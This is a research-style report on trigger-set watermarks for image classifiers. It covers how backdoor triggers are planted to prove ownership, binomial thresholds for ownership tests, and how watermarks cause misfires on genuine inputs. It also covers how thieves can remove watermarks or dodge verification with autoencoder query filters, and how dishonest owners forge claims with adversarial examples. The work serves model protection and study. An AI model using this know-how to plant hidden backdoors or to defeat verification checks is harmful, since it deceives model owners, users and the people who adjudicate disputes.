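# Trigger-set watermarks in image classifiers and their effect on genuine inputs

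## What a trigger-set watermark is and how it proves ownership

A trigger-set watermark is a group of secret images that an image classifier has learned to label in a prearranged and usually wrong way, so that the classifier's owner can recognise a stolen copy. An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "ship" or "automobile". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights until the network correctly labels a large collection of example pictures. This takes data, computing power and expertise, but copying the finished network requires almost none of these. If a rival's classifier gives the secret images the same prearranged labels, it very probably derives from the owner's.

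A classifier uses the same weights to process trigger images and genuine inputs, so training it to give the watermark's odd answers can also change how it handles genuine inputs.

### Why owners want a test that needs only queries

*Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) describes two ways a model can leave its owner's control. A customer may obtain a copy legally and then resell access to it in breach of the licence. Or an attacker who can only send pictures to a paid service may train a new model on its answers to many queries, which is called model extraction. In both cases the thief can run the copy on a private server and sell its predictions. The burden of proof generally lies with the owner, who can see only the labels the copy returns.

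Marks inside the weights are of little use in that position, because reading them requires the weights themselves ("white-box" access), which a suspect has every reason to withhold. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) credits Uchida and colleagues (2017) with the pioneering method of this kind. A trigger-set watermark needs only "black-box" access, in which the owner or a judge sends images and reads the labels. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that the suspect need not know a test is under way.

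Marks in AI-generated content identify a picture or a text as machine-made, rather than proving who owns a model. According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Act requires providers to make generated sound, images, video and text detectable as artificial. The Commission published a code of practice on the subject in June 2026, as Munch (2026) reported in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. These marks are embedded in the output, and *NWaaS* (2025) notes that such methods mainly suit models whose outputs hold a lot of information, such as images. A classifier outputs one label out of ten or a thousand, which leaves hardly any room for a mark.

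### The definition and the procedure

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard formal account. Let $f(x)$ be the true label of an input $x$, meaning the label a person would give it, which is undefined where no label makes sense. The owner picks a set of inputs $T$ and assigns each one a class $T_L(x) \neq f(x)$. An abstract picture has no true label in a list of animals and vehicles, so any class satisfies the condition; one abstract image in the paper's experiments was labelled "automobile". Other schemes use altered photographs or noise. In this report, "trigger set" means the inputs together with their assigned labels.

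Write $\overline{D}$ for all inputs that have a true label and $\hat{M}$ for the watermarked model. For some small error rate $\varepsilon$, the model must satisfy

$$\Pr_{x \in \overline{D} \setminus T}[\hat{M}(x) \neq f(x)] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_{x \in T}[\hat{M}(x) \neq T_L(x)] \le \varepsilon .$$

The watermarked model classifies nearly all other inputs correctly and gives nearly all triggers their assigned labels. Security researchers call this a backdoor and usually treat it as an attack, in which someone plants hidden behaviour in a model that other people will rely on. Adi and colleagues use the backdoor to help the owner prove that the model is theirs.

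Their procedure has three parts: generating the secret key, marking the model, and verifying a suspect model. For the key, they took 100 abstract images, the triggers, and assigned each a random class. To mark the model, they added two triggers to every batch of 100 ordinary training images, either from the start of training or during extra training on a finished network. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the marked networks gave the assigned label to all 100 triggers, a trigger accuracy of 100%. An unmarked network matched 7 of the labels on CIFAR-10 and 1 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

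An image can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more per class, and the surface where the predicted class changes is the decision boundary. An unmarked network would put most of the triggers in regions for classes other than the ones the owner chose. Learning the watermark reshapes the boundary until each trigger lies in a region for its chosen class. Genuine inputs lie in the same space, so reshaping the boundary can change their predicted classes too.

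To verify ownership, the owner gives the triggers and their labels to a judge, who confirms that the labels are wrong, queries the suspect model with the triggers and counts how many of its answers match the labels. Not every answer has to match, because a thief may have fine-tuned the copy, that is, trained it further on other data, usually in smaller steps. The thief may do this to improve the model or to remove the watermark. Any alteration of a stolen model meant to remove the watermark is called a removal attack.

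Without a further safeguard, anybody could send arbitrary pictures to a stranger's model, record its answers and present the list as a trigger set. Adi and colleagues prevent this with a cryptographic commitment. The owner combines each trigger and each label with a random string, computes a code from the result, and publishes the codes on a time-stamped public board before any dispute. The codes are hiding, so nobody can work out the triggers from them, and binding, so the owner cannot later substitute a different image or label. In a dispute, the owner reveals the triggers and random strings, and the judge checks them against the codes. Anyone who sees the triggers can retrain a stolen model to answer them differently, so the basic scheme assumes that the judge keeps them confidential. Adi and colleagues also sketch a version in which the owner proves the match without disclosing the triggers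 used to establish it.

### How many matches are enough

An unrelated model will agree with a few of the assigned labels by luck. Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, turn this into a standard statistical test. (Their classifiers represent each class by one very long vector, but the test looks only at labels and applies to any model.) Suppose there are $K$ triggers and $C$ classes, and the owner drew every label at random with equal chances. A model with no connection to the secret key then matches each label with probability $1/C$, and the chance that it reaches $m$ matches or more is

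$$\Pr(M \ge m) = \sum_{j=m}^{K} \binom{K}{j} \left(\frac{1}{C}\right)^{j} \left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)^{K-j}.$$

With 50 triggers and 10 classes, an unrelated model is expected to produce 5 matches by chance. It produces ten or more about 2.5% of the time and eleven or more 0.935% of the time, so the owner needs at least eleven to pass a test at the 1% level. The probability of thirteen or more is 0.1005%, just too high for the 0.1% level, so the owner needs fourteen, which an unrelated model reaches with probability 0.029%. The thresholds fall as the number of classes rises. For the 1% and 0.1% levels, they are 16 and 18 matches with 6 classes, and 7 and 8 with 26 classes.

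These thresholds are low. Eleven matches out of 50 is a trigger accuracy of 22%, so a stolen copy that had lost 39 of its 50 trigger responses would still meet the threshold at the 1% level. Poursiami and colleagues checked the formula by running 36,000 tests per dataset with trigger sets unrelated to the model. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 0.925% of the tests reached eleven matches, compared with the predicted 0.935%.

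The ownership test works because the owner assigns the trigger labels at random, so it doesn't need the model's answers to be random too. If a network with ten classes labels every abstract picture "frog", it will match only the triggers that were assigned "frog", on average one in ten. Adi and colleagues assumed that a model's answers to meaningless inputs are random, with each class equally likely, but this is far from true of any single network. In *ChainMarks*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fed ten million random inputs to a network trained on CIFAR-10. It put 99.6% of them in one class and never used five of the ten classes.

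Choi and colleagues prefer to fit the threshold to the skewed distribution. They conclude that for 100 triggers and 10 classes, the chance of reaching 14 matches by luck is below one in ten million. That threshold looks too low, which favours the accuser. Their formula sets the expected number of matches at exactly 10, which assumes that each class has exactly a tenth of the labels. If the labels are random, the class the network predicts most often will have 14 or more of the 100 labels about one time in eight, and then an innocent model reaches the threshold. The plain binomial formula also gives one in eight.

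The $1/C$ argument fails altogether for schemes that give every trigger the same label, so the judge has to set the threshold by experiment. Liu and colleagues describe three options. The judge can train several independent models and take the highest score any of them gets on the triggers, extract several copies from the owner's model and take the lowest score, or average the scores over both groups. Raising the threshold protects innocent developers but lets more altered copies go undetected. Liu and colleagues consider the average the most sensible choice in practice.

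### Two errors that are easy to confuse

A false ownership match occurs when an independently trained model passes the ownership test. It harms a rival developer who stole nothing. The binomial formula bounds the probability of a false match only if the owner is honest. A dishonest owner can commit in advance to adversarial examples, which are images with small calculated changes that push a network into a chosen wrong answer. These images often fool other networks trained for the same task, including networks trained later, so the time-stamped commitment does not prevent this. Liu and colleagues used this method to make false claims succeed against every scheme they tested and against the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service.

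A misfire occurs when a watermarked model gives a genuine input the wrong label because the input sets off the watermark's response. Suppose a photo-sorting app runs on a watermarked network and labels a user's picture of a patterned rug "automobile" because one of the triggers is a similar swirl of colour. The error affects an ordinary user, even though nobody is disputing ownership.

Reducing one error does not necessarily reduce the other. Raising the threshold from 11 matches to 14 makes accidental false ownership matches about thirty times rarer but does not change the rate of misfires, since the model is the same. *SEW* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists two separate requirements. "Integrity" means that independent models do not pass the test. "Specificity" means that only the original trigger pattern produces the watermark's response, not similar patterns. The paper requires specificity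 because attackers can use approximate triggers to erase a watermark, but specificity also affects misfires, because a wider range of inputs that produce the response is more likely to include a genuine one.

Training on triggers may shift the decision boundary in places unrelated to the triggers. A photograph near such a place can then get a different label without resembling any trigger, so not every changed label is a misfire.

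### What "functionality-preserving" leaves open

Adi and colleagues do require that a watermark leave the model's ordinary work intact. They call a scheme functionality-preserving if the model $M$ without the watermark and the model $\hat{M}$ with it are about equally accurate:

$$\Pr_{x \in \overline{D}}[M(x) = f(x)] \approx \Pr_{x \in \overline{D}}[\hat{M}(x) = f(x)].$$

Researchers check this by comparing clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs, without triggers, that each model classifies correctly. The formal proof that the scheme meets the requirement is short because it assumes accuracy outside the trigger set, which is part of the definition of a backdoor, and adds only that triggers are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible inputs. Whether a real network is accurate outside the trigger set has to be tested by experiment.

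The condition concerns an average, so it does not specify which genuine inputs may change labels, or how many. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) shows that two models with accuracies of 90% and 91% may give different labels on anywhere from 1% to 19% of inputs, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that this share, called the disagreement rate, cannot exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, and that accuracy alone does not determine it. The CIFAR-10 networks of Adi and colleagues were 93.42% accurate without the watermark and 93.81% accurate with it when trained from scratch, so their labels could differ on anywhere from 39 to 1,277 of the 10,000 test images.

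Two separately trained models would disagree on some inputs even if neither had a watermark. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) compared pairs of chemistry classifiers trained on different random samples of the same data. Their accuracies differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but their predictions differed on 8.0% to 21.8% of molecules. Measuring a watermark's effect on predictions for genuine inputs fairly therefore requires a second unmarked model, to show how many predictions change through retraining alone.

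Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking*, set a stricter requirement. The marked and unmarked models must give the same label to all but a small fraction of test inputs, which limits the disagreement rate. In practice, however, they use clean accuracy as a proxy for this condition, so they again rely on an average over the test set.

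## How trigger images and their labels are chosen

The rate of misfires depends on how much of the input space the network assigns a trigger's label to, and on how many genuine inputs lie there. The owner influences both by choosing the triggers and their labels. Lederer and colleagues sort triggers into five types: pictures from outside the task, genuine pictures with a pattern stamped on them, pictures with noise, slightly altered pictures near the decision boundary, and unaltered genuine pictures with wrong labels.

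Namba and Sakuma (2019), in *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting*, compared nine existing kinds of trigger with one of their own. One of their datasets was GTSRB, a German collection of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes, which they resized to 32 by 32 pixels. For the classifier trained on GTSRB, they labelled every trigger in seven of the nine existing kinds "20 km/h speed limit".

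### Pictures from outside the task

Adi and colleagues chose their abstract trigger images and the labels at random so that the triggers would be unrelated, and someone who learned a few would learn nothing about the rest. MPAI, a standards organisation for AI-based data coding, describes the same method.

In a sign classifier, an abstract trigger image is very unlike the training photographs of signs, so those photographs don't determine how the network labels it. The genuine inputs most likely to resemble it are photographs of damaged signs, such as those covered in graffiti or torn stickers. Triggers that share a label have no feature in common, so the network has to memorise each one separately.

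Triggers can also come from another dataset. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, used such triggers as well as logos and noise, and Lederer and colleagues credit them with the first black-box scheme. Four of the seven authors also hold an IBM patent on the method (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021, *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking*). Their example is a handwritten "1" that the network learns to label "airplane". They describe this as giving the network a new function, because it now recognises a kind of picture it was never meant to handle.

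For the sign classifier, Namba and Sakuma used 6,742 handwritten 1s, all labelled "20 km/h", alongside 37,248 ordinary training pictures. The network learns a general rule from so many versions of one shape, and that rule should also cover handwritten 1s it has never seen. A genuine input could fit the rule if it shows a pale upright stroke on a dark background, such as the white arrow on a blue "ahead only" sign at dusk.

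A third source of outside pictures is noise. In DeepSigns, a scheme by Rouhani and colleagues that Namba and Sakuma include in their comparison, each trigger is an image of random pixels with a random label. Rouhani and colleagues choose images whose internal representations in the network are far from those of the training pictures in every class. A working camera doesn't produce such images, so these triggers probably have the fewest lookalikes among genuine inputs.

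### Genuine pictures with something added

To make a stamped trigger, Gu and colleagues take a training picture of a car, print the word "TEST" on it and relabel it "airplane". The unstamped picture stays in the training data as "automobile". The two pictures differ only in the stamp, so the network learns to predict "airplane" from the stamp.

Learning this rule takes many examples. Namba and Sakuma used 37,046 stamped triggers for the sign classifier, 202 fewer than the ordinary training pictures. The difference is presumably the genuine 20 km/h signs, for which the trigger label would have been correct. If so, the triggers outnumbered the genuine signs in that class by about 180 to one. They used only 30 triggers for pure noise and for frontier stitching (described below). Those two methods rely on the network memorising particular images, and using more triggers reduced its accuracy.

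A stamped picture differs from a genuine one only in a small patch, so a small change could turn any genuine picture into a potential trigger. In the traffic-sign example, a sticker on the sign, lettering on a plate below it, or the text that a dashboard camera prints in the corner of each frame could resemble the stamp. Gu and colleagues say that the stamp's content, position, colour and font all help to define it. The recipe doesn't determine the trigger's specificity, which is how closely a genuine mark must match the stamp on each of these features before the network responds.

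Adding random noise to genuine pictures to make triggers can have two outcomes, according to Gu and colleagues. If the network memorises the particular noise, it responds only to the triggers it was trained on. If it generalises, it responds to any noise with the same statistical distribution, in this case Gaussian (the bell curve). The second outcome is worrying for a sign classifier because night photographs are often grainy. The owner chooses the noise but cannot be sure in advance whether the network will memorise it or generalise.

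### Pictures at the decision boundary

Frontier stitching, a method by Le Merrer and colleagues, starts with genuine pictures that the network has difficulty classifying. The owner makes a small calculated change to each one to push it towards a neighbouring class. The network misclassifies only some of the altered pictures, but the owner gives all of them the label a person would give and fine-tunes the network until it classifies them correctly. In Namba and Sakuma's example, the network classifies an altered picture of a frog as a deer, and the owner relabels it "frog".

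These triggers therefore have correct labels, unlike those in the formal definition of Adi and colleagues. They serve as evidence because adversarial examples often fool other networks too, so an independent network should get many of them wrong. Adi and colleagues object that nobody knows when adversarial examples for one network will fool another. Namba and Sakuma add that the embedding step is the same as adversarial training, a standard way to make networks more robust, so a rival who only wanted robustness could look like a thief. In their tests without any attack, frontier stitching was the only method that did not perfectly separate marked from unmarked networks, because unmarked networks sometimes labeled the triggers correctly.

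The triggers lie at the edge of the genuine data. Suppose the network reads a slightly altered "30" sign as "80", and the owner trains it to read the sign as "30". This moves the decision boundary slightly into the "80" region, so a blurred but genuine "80" sign in the reclassified strip may now be read as "30". Other blurred signs may be read correctly for the first time. Any new errors should mostly be between classes that were already easy to confuse.

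### Genuine pictures with wrong labels

Namba and Sakuma use 30 unmodified images drawn at random from the training set as triggers, and assign each a random wrong label. One photograph of a stop sign might be labeled "yield", while the network still classifies every other stop sign as "stop". They chose unmodified images to keep the triggers secret. A thief sees the query images but not the labels the owner expects, so the triggers look like any other queries.

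A trigger made by mislabeling a genuine image is surrounded by genuine inputs of its true class, so the network has to learn an exception in the middle of a region it otherwise classifies correctly. If the trigger is a photograph of a stop sign, for example, a second photograph of the same sign taken a moment later in the same light would closely resemble it. The exception may cover a very small part of the input space, but genuine inputs are common there. An abstract picture used as a trigger could change the classification of a much larger part of the space and still affect fewer genuine inputs.

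Namba and Sakuma found that exceptions of this kind also disappeared quickly when the network was fine-tuned or when its smallest weights were deleted (pruning). They therefore embed the triggers with a training step that makes the network's answers depend mainly on its largest weights.

Some trigger sets mix these recipes. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (2023) describes a scheme for finding out which of several customers leaked a model. One of its trigger sets blends a genuine handwritten digit at 90% strength with a random pattern that, at 10%, is too faint to see. Triggers close to genuine data have a drawback in this scheme, because if several customers merge their copies, the merged network may revert to the ordinary answer for them.

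### One label, many labels or a new one

If every trigger has the same label, every genuine image that mistakenly sets off the watermark gets the same wrong answer. If that label were "20 km/h" and one in a thousand of GTSRB's 12,630 test images set off the watermark, the classifier would make about 13 more false "20 km/h" readings, lowering clean accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The owner can at least choose the label with safety in mind. A false "20 km/h" reading is hazardous because it could make a car slow down for no reason, but a false "end of speed limit" reading outside a school is probably more dangerous.

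Gu and colleagues also describe a narrower arrangement, in which the owner stamps pictures from only one class and relabels them all as one other class. The network may then learn to classify a stamped car as an airplane without learning anything about stamped ships. If so, misfires would mostly affect one class of genuine input. However, training does not force the network to learn this narrower rule, because the training data contains no stamped ships labeled "ship".

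Random labels spread the errors across classes. With a hundred triggers and 43 classes, each class gets two or three triggers, so the 13 misfires above would average less than one per class. No single class prediction becomes much less reliable, but the owner can't control which mistakes occur, and some will involve dangerous classes. Random labels also make the network less likely to learn a general rule, since pictures of the same kind have different labels. Lederer and colleagues report a related scheme that derives the labels from a chaotic formula, so an attacker who knows how the owner made the images still cannot produce a valid trigger set.

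Another option is to give the triggers their own class. Lederer and colleagues describe a scheme by Zhong and colleagues that does this to leave the boundaries between the original classes almost unchanged. In their experiments, no unmarked model passed the ownership test. Sun, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting the Intellectual Properties of Deep Neural Networks with an Additional Class*, combine the extra class with steganographic images, which have information hidden in their pixels.

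If a sign classifier had a 44th class for trigger images, a genuine sign mistaken for a trigger would still be misclassified, but the error would be easy to notice because the 44th class corresponds to no real sign. The software could discard that answer and use the network's second choice. However, a thief who has the network can do the same. Anyone who inspects the last layer can see the extra output, and deleting it removes the watermark's answer.

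### Searching for a better place for the stamp

A stamp can also mislead networks that have no watermark. If the word "TEST" covers the number on a speed-limit sign, any classifier may misread the sign, and some will happen to give the assigned label. According to *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking* (Guo and Potkonjak, 2019), a prominent stamp risks such accidental matches, while a faint one may stop working when a thief fine-tunes the copied network.

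They search for a good position with differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidate solutions by trial and error. It begins with random placements of the stamp. To make a new candidate $P$, the program takes three existing ones and adds a scaled difference between two of them to the third:

$$P = P_0 + F\,(P_1 - P_2).$$

The program stamps 640 training pictures at a new position and runs them through an unwatermarked network. If the network classifies more of them correctly than it did with the old position, the new position replaces the old one. After many rounds, the remaining positions are those that reduce the network's accuracy least.

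Guo and Potkonjak applied the search to two kinds of stamp. For a logo, the program set the position and the strength of blending. For a "key" of 64 coloured pixels that spell out a 128-bit message, it could move each pixel separately. When the program combined candidates by pairing their pixels at random, the share of correct answers stalled at about 0.89, so the researchers had it pair each pixel with the nearest one instead. In the resulting patterns, the key's pixels had moved towards the edges of the picture, away from the object.

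The "false positive rate" here is the probability that an unwatermarked network gives a stamped picture its assigned label. On CIFAR-10, the search cut this rate to as little as a tenth of the rate for a key of equally strong pixels in random positions. For the logo, the rate was about half that of Zhang and colleagues' original placement. The search used only one network, but the improvement carried over to networks of other designs.

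Guo and Potkonjak calculate that even halving an unmarked network's match rate makes it over 25,000 times less likely to pass a test that requires 15 matches out of 20. This assumes that the 20 answers are independent. But all the pictures have the same stamp, so a network misled by it once is likely to be misled again, and the real reduction is probably smaller.

The rate measures false ownership matches with rival models, not misfires. Measuring misfires would require showing the *watermarked* network genuine pictures without the stamp and counting how many get the trigger's label. The new positions might even cause some misfires. The edges of traffic-sign photographs mostly show sky, leaves and neighbouring signs, and a network trained to detect a pattern of bright pixels there might respond to some of that background.

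The search did help with the trade-off between faint and prominent stamps. The key in Guo and Potkonjak's earlier work was too faint to see and produced few accidental matches, but fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures cut its trigger accuracy by 74 percentage points. The new key, which has stronger pixels in better positions, lost 0.3 points.

### Why a fixed set of real images is a weakness

Several of these methods require the owner to keep a specific set of images secret for as long as anyone might steal the model. Once a judge has seen the images, they may leak and be useless in the next dispute. Adi and colleagues suggest embedding several sets in advance and disclosing a different one each time, but the number of sets is limited because too many triggers reduce the network's accuracy.

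Testing a suspect's service exposes the trigger images even if the judge leaks nothing, because the owner has to send them to the suspect's server. The server can record both the images and the copied model's outputs, which are the secret labels if the watermark is intact. After an accusation, the thief can search the records for odd queries and train the copy to classify them differently.

Disclosure is a bigger problem when the pictures are private or under licence. Street photographs may show faces and number plates, and a training licence may not allow the owner to give the pictures to a court or a competitor. The cryptographic version by Adi and colleagues hides the triggers used for the final proof, but the owner must still reveal others. The owner prepares four times the minimum number of triggers and reveals about half, chosen at random, to show that their labels are wrong. Adi and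 colleagues consider this acceptable when the triggers are random images, but it would be much harder to accept for patients' photographs in a skin-cancer classifier.

The owner may not have any suitable pictures. Yan, Li and Wang (2024), in *Data-Free Watermark for Deep Neural Networks by Truncated Adversarial Distillation*, point out that the training data may be unavailable when a company sells a model or transfers its copyright. They focus on keeping the model accurate while embedding a watermark, but a buyer without the original training pictures also couldn't relabel or stamp them.

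Finally, a thief can screen for queries that look unusual. Namba and Sakuma built such a filter with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. Trained on ordinary pictures, it reconstructs them well but tends to lose stamps and noise. The filter flags a query if the reconstruction differs too much from the original, or if the classifier's output for the two differs too much. The thief then answers flagged queries by classifying the reconstruction instead of the original. The table gives the share of triggers that the filter flagged.

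| Kind of trigger | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Word "test" in grey | 14% | 98% |
| Word "test" in blue | 95% | 100% |
| Noise added to genuine pictures | 51% | 100% |
| Handwritten 1s | 12% | 27% |
| Pure noise | 100% | 100% |
| Frontier stitching | 3% | 100% |

Each of the two checks was set to flag about 5% of ordinary pictures, so the full filter would flag between 5% and 10% of them. It flagged 12% of the handwritten 1s among traffic signs, which is barely above that range. A program therefore can't always easily spot pictures from outside the task, perhaps because a plain digit on a black background is simple to reconstruct. A person reading the query log would notice such a digit at once. Namba and Sakuma did not test abstract pictures.

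Guo and Potkonjak argue that stamps avoid some of these problems. The owner can put a stamp on any number of new pictures, and a logo or coded message in the stamp connects it to the owner. A finite set of arbitrary images has no such connection, so it needs cryptographic commitments, and its small size limits the strength of the proof. However, the stamp is a single secret, and every stamped query displays it. Other designers generate the triggers instead of collecting them. Lederer and colleagues describe a scheme by Zhu and colleagues in which a one-way function produces a chain of noise images and their labels from one starting picture.

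## How learning the triggers changes answers to real inputs

Each time training adjusts the shared weights to raise an abstract picture's "automobile" score, the network's scores for photographs of cats change too. The change is usually tiny, but it can change the label of a photograph near the decision boundary.

### One set of weights for two tasks

Gan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, write the quantity that watermark training minimises as

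$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, D_c) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(\theta, D_w).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $D_c$ for the ordinary training pictures and $D_w$ for the triggers. $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss, which measures how wrong the answers are, and $\alpha$ sets how much the triggers count.

Suppose one training step uses a single trigger $t$ and moves the weights by a small amount $\eta$ in the direction that reduces the trigger's loss $\ell(t)$. To a first approximation, the score $s(x)$ that the network gives some class for a genuine input $x$ changes by

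$$\Delta s(x) \approx -\eta\, \nabla_\theta s(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(t).$$

The first gradient measures how strongly the score of $x$ depends on each weight, and the second measures how strongly the trigger's loss does. If $x$ and $t$ rely on entirely different weights, the product is zero and the score does not change. The more they rely on the same weights, the more the score changes.

Training on ordinary pictures counteracts the effect of the triggers. If a training step on a trigger makes the network misclassify an ordinary photograph from the training set, later steps on that photograph correct the error. Li and Wang (2022), in *Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks*, fine-tuned finished classifiers on 50 triggers alone until the network had learned 90% of them, and report that this "always devastated the model". Adding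 500 training pictures, or 500 artificial ones from an image generator, protected the accuracy. The artificial pictures worked best, but the pictures themselves may not be the reason, because Li and Wang also trained on them differently, using the network's original scores for every class as the targets. Bellafqira and Coatrieux (2022), in *DICTION*, saw a similar drop in accuracy when they fine-tuned a network only on triggers.

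These repairs work directly only on pictures in the training data. A new photograph that falls between them can keep its changed label.

### A classifier small enough to work out by hand

A classifier could represent every input as an arrow of length 1 in three dimensions and add up the arrows of each class's training examples. It would then assign a new input to the class whose sum makes the smallest angle with the input's arrow.

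Let the sum for class A be (100, 0, 0) and the sum for class B be (0, 100, 0). All genuine inputs have a third coordinate of zero, so we can describe each one by its angle $\varphi$, measured from A's sum towards B's. The boundary is at 45 degrees, with A below it and B above.

The owner now adds $n$ copies of the trigger (0, 0.6, 0.8) to class A. This trigger has a lot in common with class B: the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. A's sum becomes $(100,\ 0.6n,\ 0.8n)$, and its cosine with the trigger is

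$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{10{,}000 + n^2}}.$$

This exceeds 0.6 only when $n$ is greater than 75, so the classifier needs 76 copies to learn the trigger. Each copy also tilts A's sum towards B. A genuine input is on the new boundary when its cosines with the two sums are equal, which gives

$$\tan\varphi = \frac{100}{\sqrt{10{,}000+n^2} - 0.6\,n}.$$

| Copies of the trigger | Trigger's cosine with A (B: 0.6) | Trigger learned? | Boundary |
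|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 45.0° |
| 20 | 0.196 | no | 48.0° |
| 76 | 0.605 | yes | 51.3° |
| 200 | 0.894 | yes | 44.0° |

With 76 copies, the classifier labels every genuine B input between 45 and 51.3 degrees as A. That is 7% of B's inputs if they are spread evenly from 45 to 135 degrees. Twenty copies already move the boundary by 3 degrees without giving the owner a watermark. Beyond 76 copies the boundary moves back, because A's sum turns away from the genuine inputs. From 188 copies on, the classifier mislabels some genuine A inputs instead.

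The trigger (0, 0, 1), by contrast, is at right angles to both sums, so a single copy is enough for the classifier to label it A. Its cosine with A becomes 0.01, and its cosine with B is still 0. The boundary moves by little more than a thousandth of a degree.

Overlap with genuine data is only part of the explanation. The learning method also matters. Suppose the sums were (100, 0, 38) for A and (0, 100, −38) for B. The first trigger would then score 30.4 for A and 29.6 for B before dividing by the sums' equal lengths, so it would get the label A, and the boundary would be at exactly 45 degrees. Genuine inputs have zero in the third coordinate, so the values there don't affect their labels. Adding copies alone can't produce these sums, because every copy changes the second coordinate as well as the third. A learning method that also corrected its mistakes on genuine inputs could get close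 to them.

Learning a trigger therefore has little effect on answers to genuine inputs if the trigger differs from genuine data in some way that the classifier can use separately. In a deep network, it is hard to tell in advance whether it does, because the early layers learn their own representation of each picture during training. They may give a trigger its own direction even if its pixels resemble a genuine photograph. An abstract swirl, on the other hand, may activate the same texture detectors as a frog, even though the two look nothing alike to a person. This means a trigger with out-of-distribution pixels won't necessarily behave like (0, 0, 1) inside the network, and the copy counts in the table don't carry over to deep networks.

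### The same effect in hyperdimensional classifiers

In October 2026, Poursiami and colleagues published tests of watermarks in hyperdimensional classifiers, which work much like the toy. A fixed formula turns each input into a vector of 10,000 numbers, and the classifier compares that vector's direction with the direction of one stored vector per class.

They compared three ways of building the class vectors. The single-pass model adds up the training examples once, as in the toy example. AdaptHD and OnlineHD go through the data repeatedly and change the vectors only after a mistake, adding the example to the correct class and subtracting it from the wrongly predicted one. OnlineHD also makes larger corrections for unfamiliar examples. They trained ordinary neural networks for comparison.

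The four datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), ISOLET (recordings of spoken letters) and UCI-HAR (smartphone motion data from activities such as walking and sitting). For each dataset, a secret key generated 50 synthetic triggers with random labels. The triggers were geometric patterns for the image datasets and random numbers for the other two. The researchers define exposure as the number of trigger copies divided by the number of genuine training examples. At 1% exposure on MNIST, the training data contains nine copies of each trigger and 43,200 genuine digits.

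At that exposure, both error-driven models learned nearly all the triggers, averaging 47.7 to 50 matches out of 50. Each model's largest loss of clean accuracy was on ISOLET, at 0.13 percentage points for AdaptHD, 0.58 for OnlineHD and 0.34 for the ordinary networks. These figures are averages over only three training runs, and OnlineHD gained 2.04 points on UCI-HAR, so a loss of 0.58 could easily be chance.

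The single-pass model did not learn the triggers at 1% exposure. Its matches stayed near the number expected by luck.

| Dataset | Matches at 1% exposure | Expected by luck | Exposure needed to verify ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.7 | 5.0 | 15% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.0 | 5.0 | fails the 0.1% test even at 50% |
| ISOLET | 3.0 | 1.9 | 7.5% |
| UCI-HAR | 7.7 | 8.3 | 25% |

Poursiami and colleagues explain the failure by splitting up the similarity between a trigger's vector $h_k$ and the vector $c$ of its assigned class. With $R$ copies of every trigger,

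$$\langle h_k, c\rangle = R\,\|h_k\|^2 + \langle h_k, c_{\text{clean}}\rangle + R\sum_{j\neq k}\langle h_k, h_j\rangle,$$

where $c_{\text{clean}}$ is the sum of the class's genuine examples and $j$ runs over the other triggers with the same label. The first term favours the assigned class, but the other two can favour a rival. More copies strengthen the first term, and they also strengthen the interference between triggers and pull the class vector away from its genuine examples.

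At the higher exposures, the single-pass model lost little accuracy on MNIST and ISOLET, but a substantial amount on UCI-HAR. In an experiment on overwriting, an attacker took the watermarked model and added 50 new triggers, 20 copies of each, with a small set of genuine examples. Those 1,000 copies amount to about 2% of the original training set on MNIST, 19% on UCI-HAR and 22% on ISOLET. The single-pass model lost no accuracy on MNIST, 17.8 points on UCI-HAR and 42.2 points on ISOLET.

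The error-driven models also lost accuracy. On ISOLET, AdaptHD lost 10.4 points and OnlineHD 15.7, and OnlineHD lost 25.2 on UCI-HAR. Correcting mistakes evidently protects genuine inputs only when there are enough genuine examples to produce the corrections. The ordinary networks lost at most 0.9 points under the same attack, although they learned only 19 to 32 of the attacker's triggers on average. Poursiami and colleagues say the difference arises because a hyperdimensional classifier stores everything it has learned in one vector per class, while a neural network spreads it over many layers of weights.

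### Why large networks usually absorb the triggers

Large neural networks can often fit every mislabelled example and still classify new inputs about as well as before, a phenomenon known as benign overfitting. This runs against older statistical intuition, since a curve that bends to pass through every faulty measurement usually predicts new measurements badly. *Reliable Model Watermarking* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses benign overfitting to explain why trigger sets barely affect standard test scores, as long as the number of triggers stays within the network's capacity.

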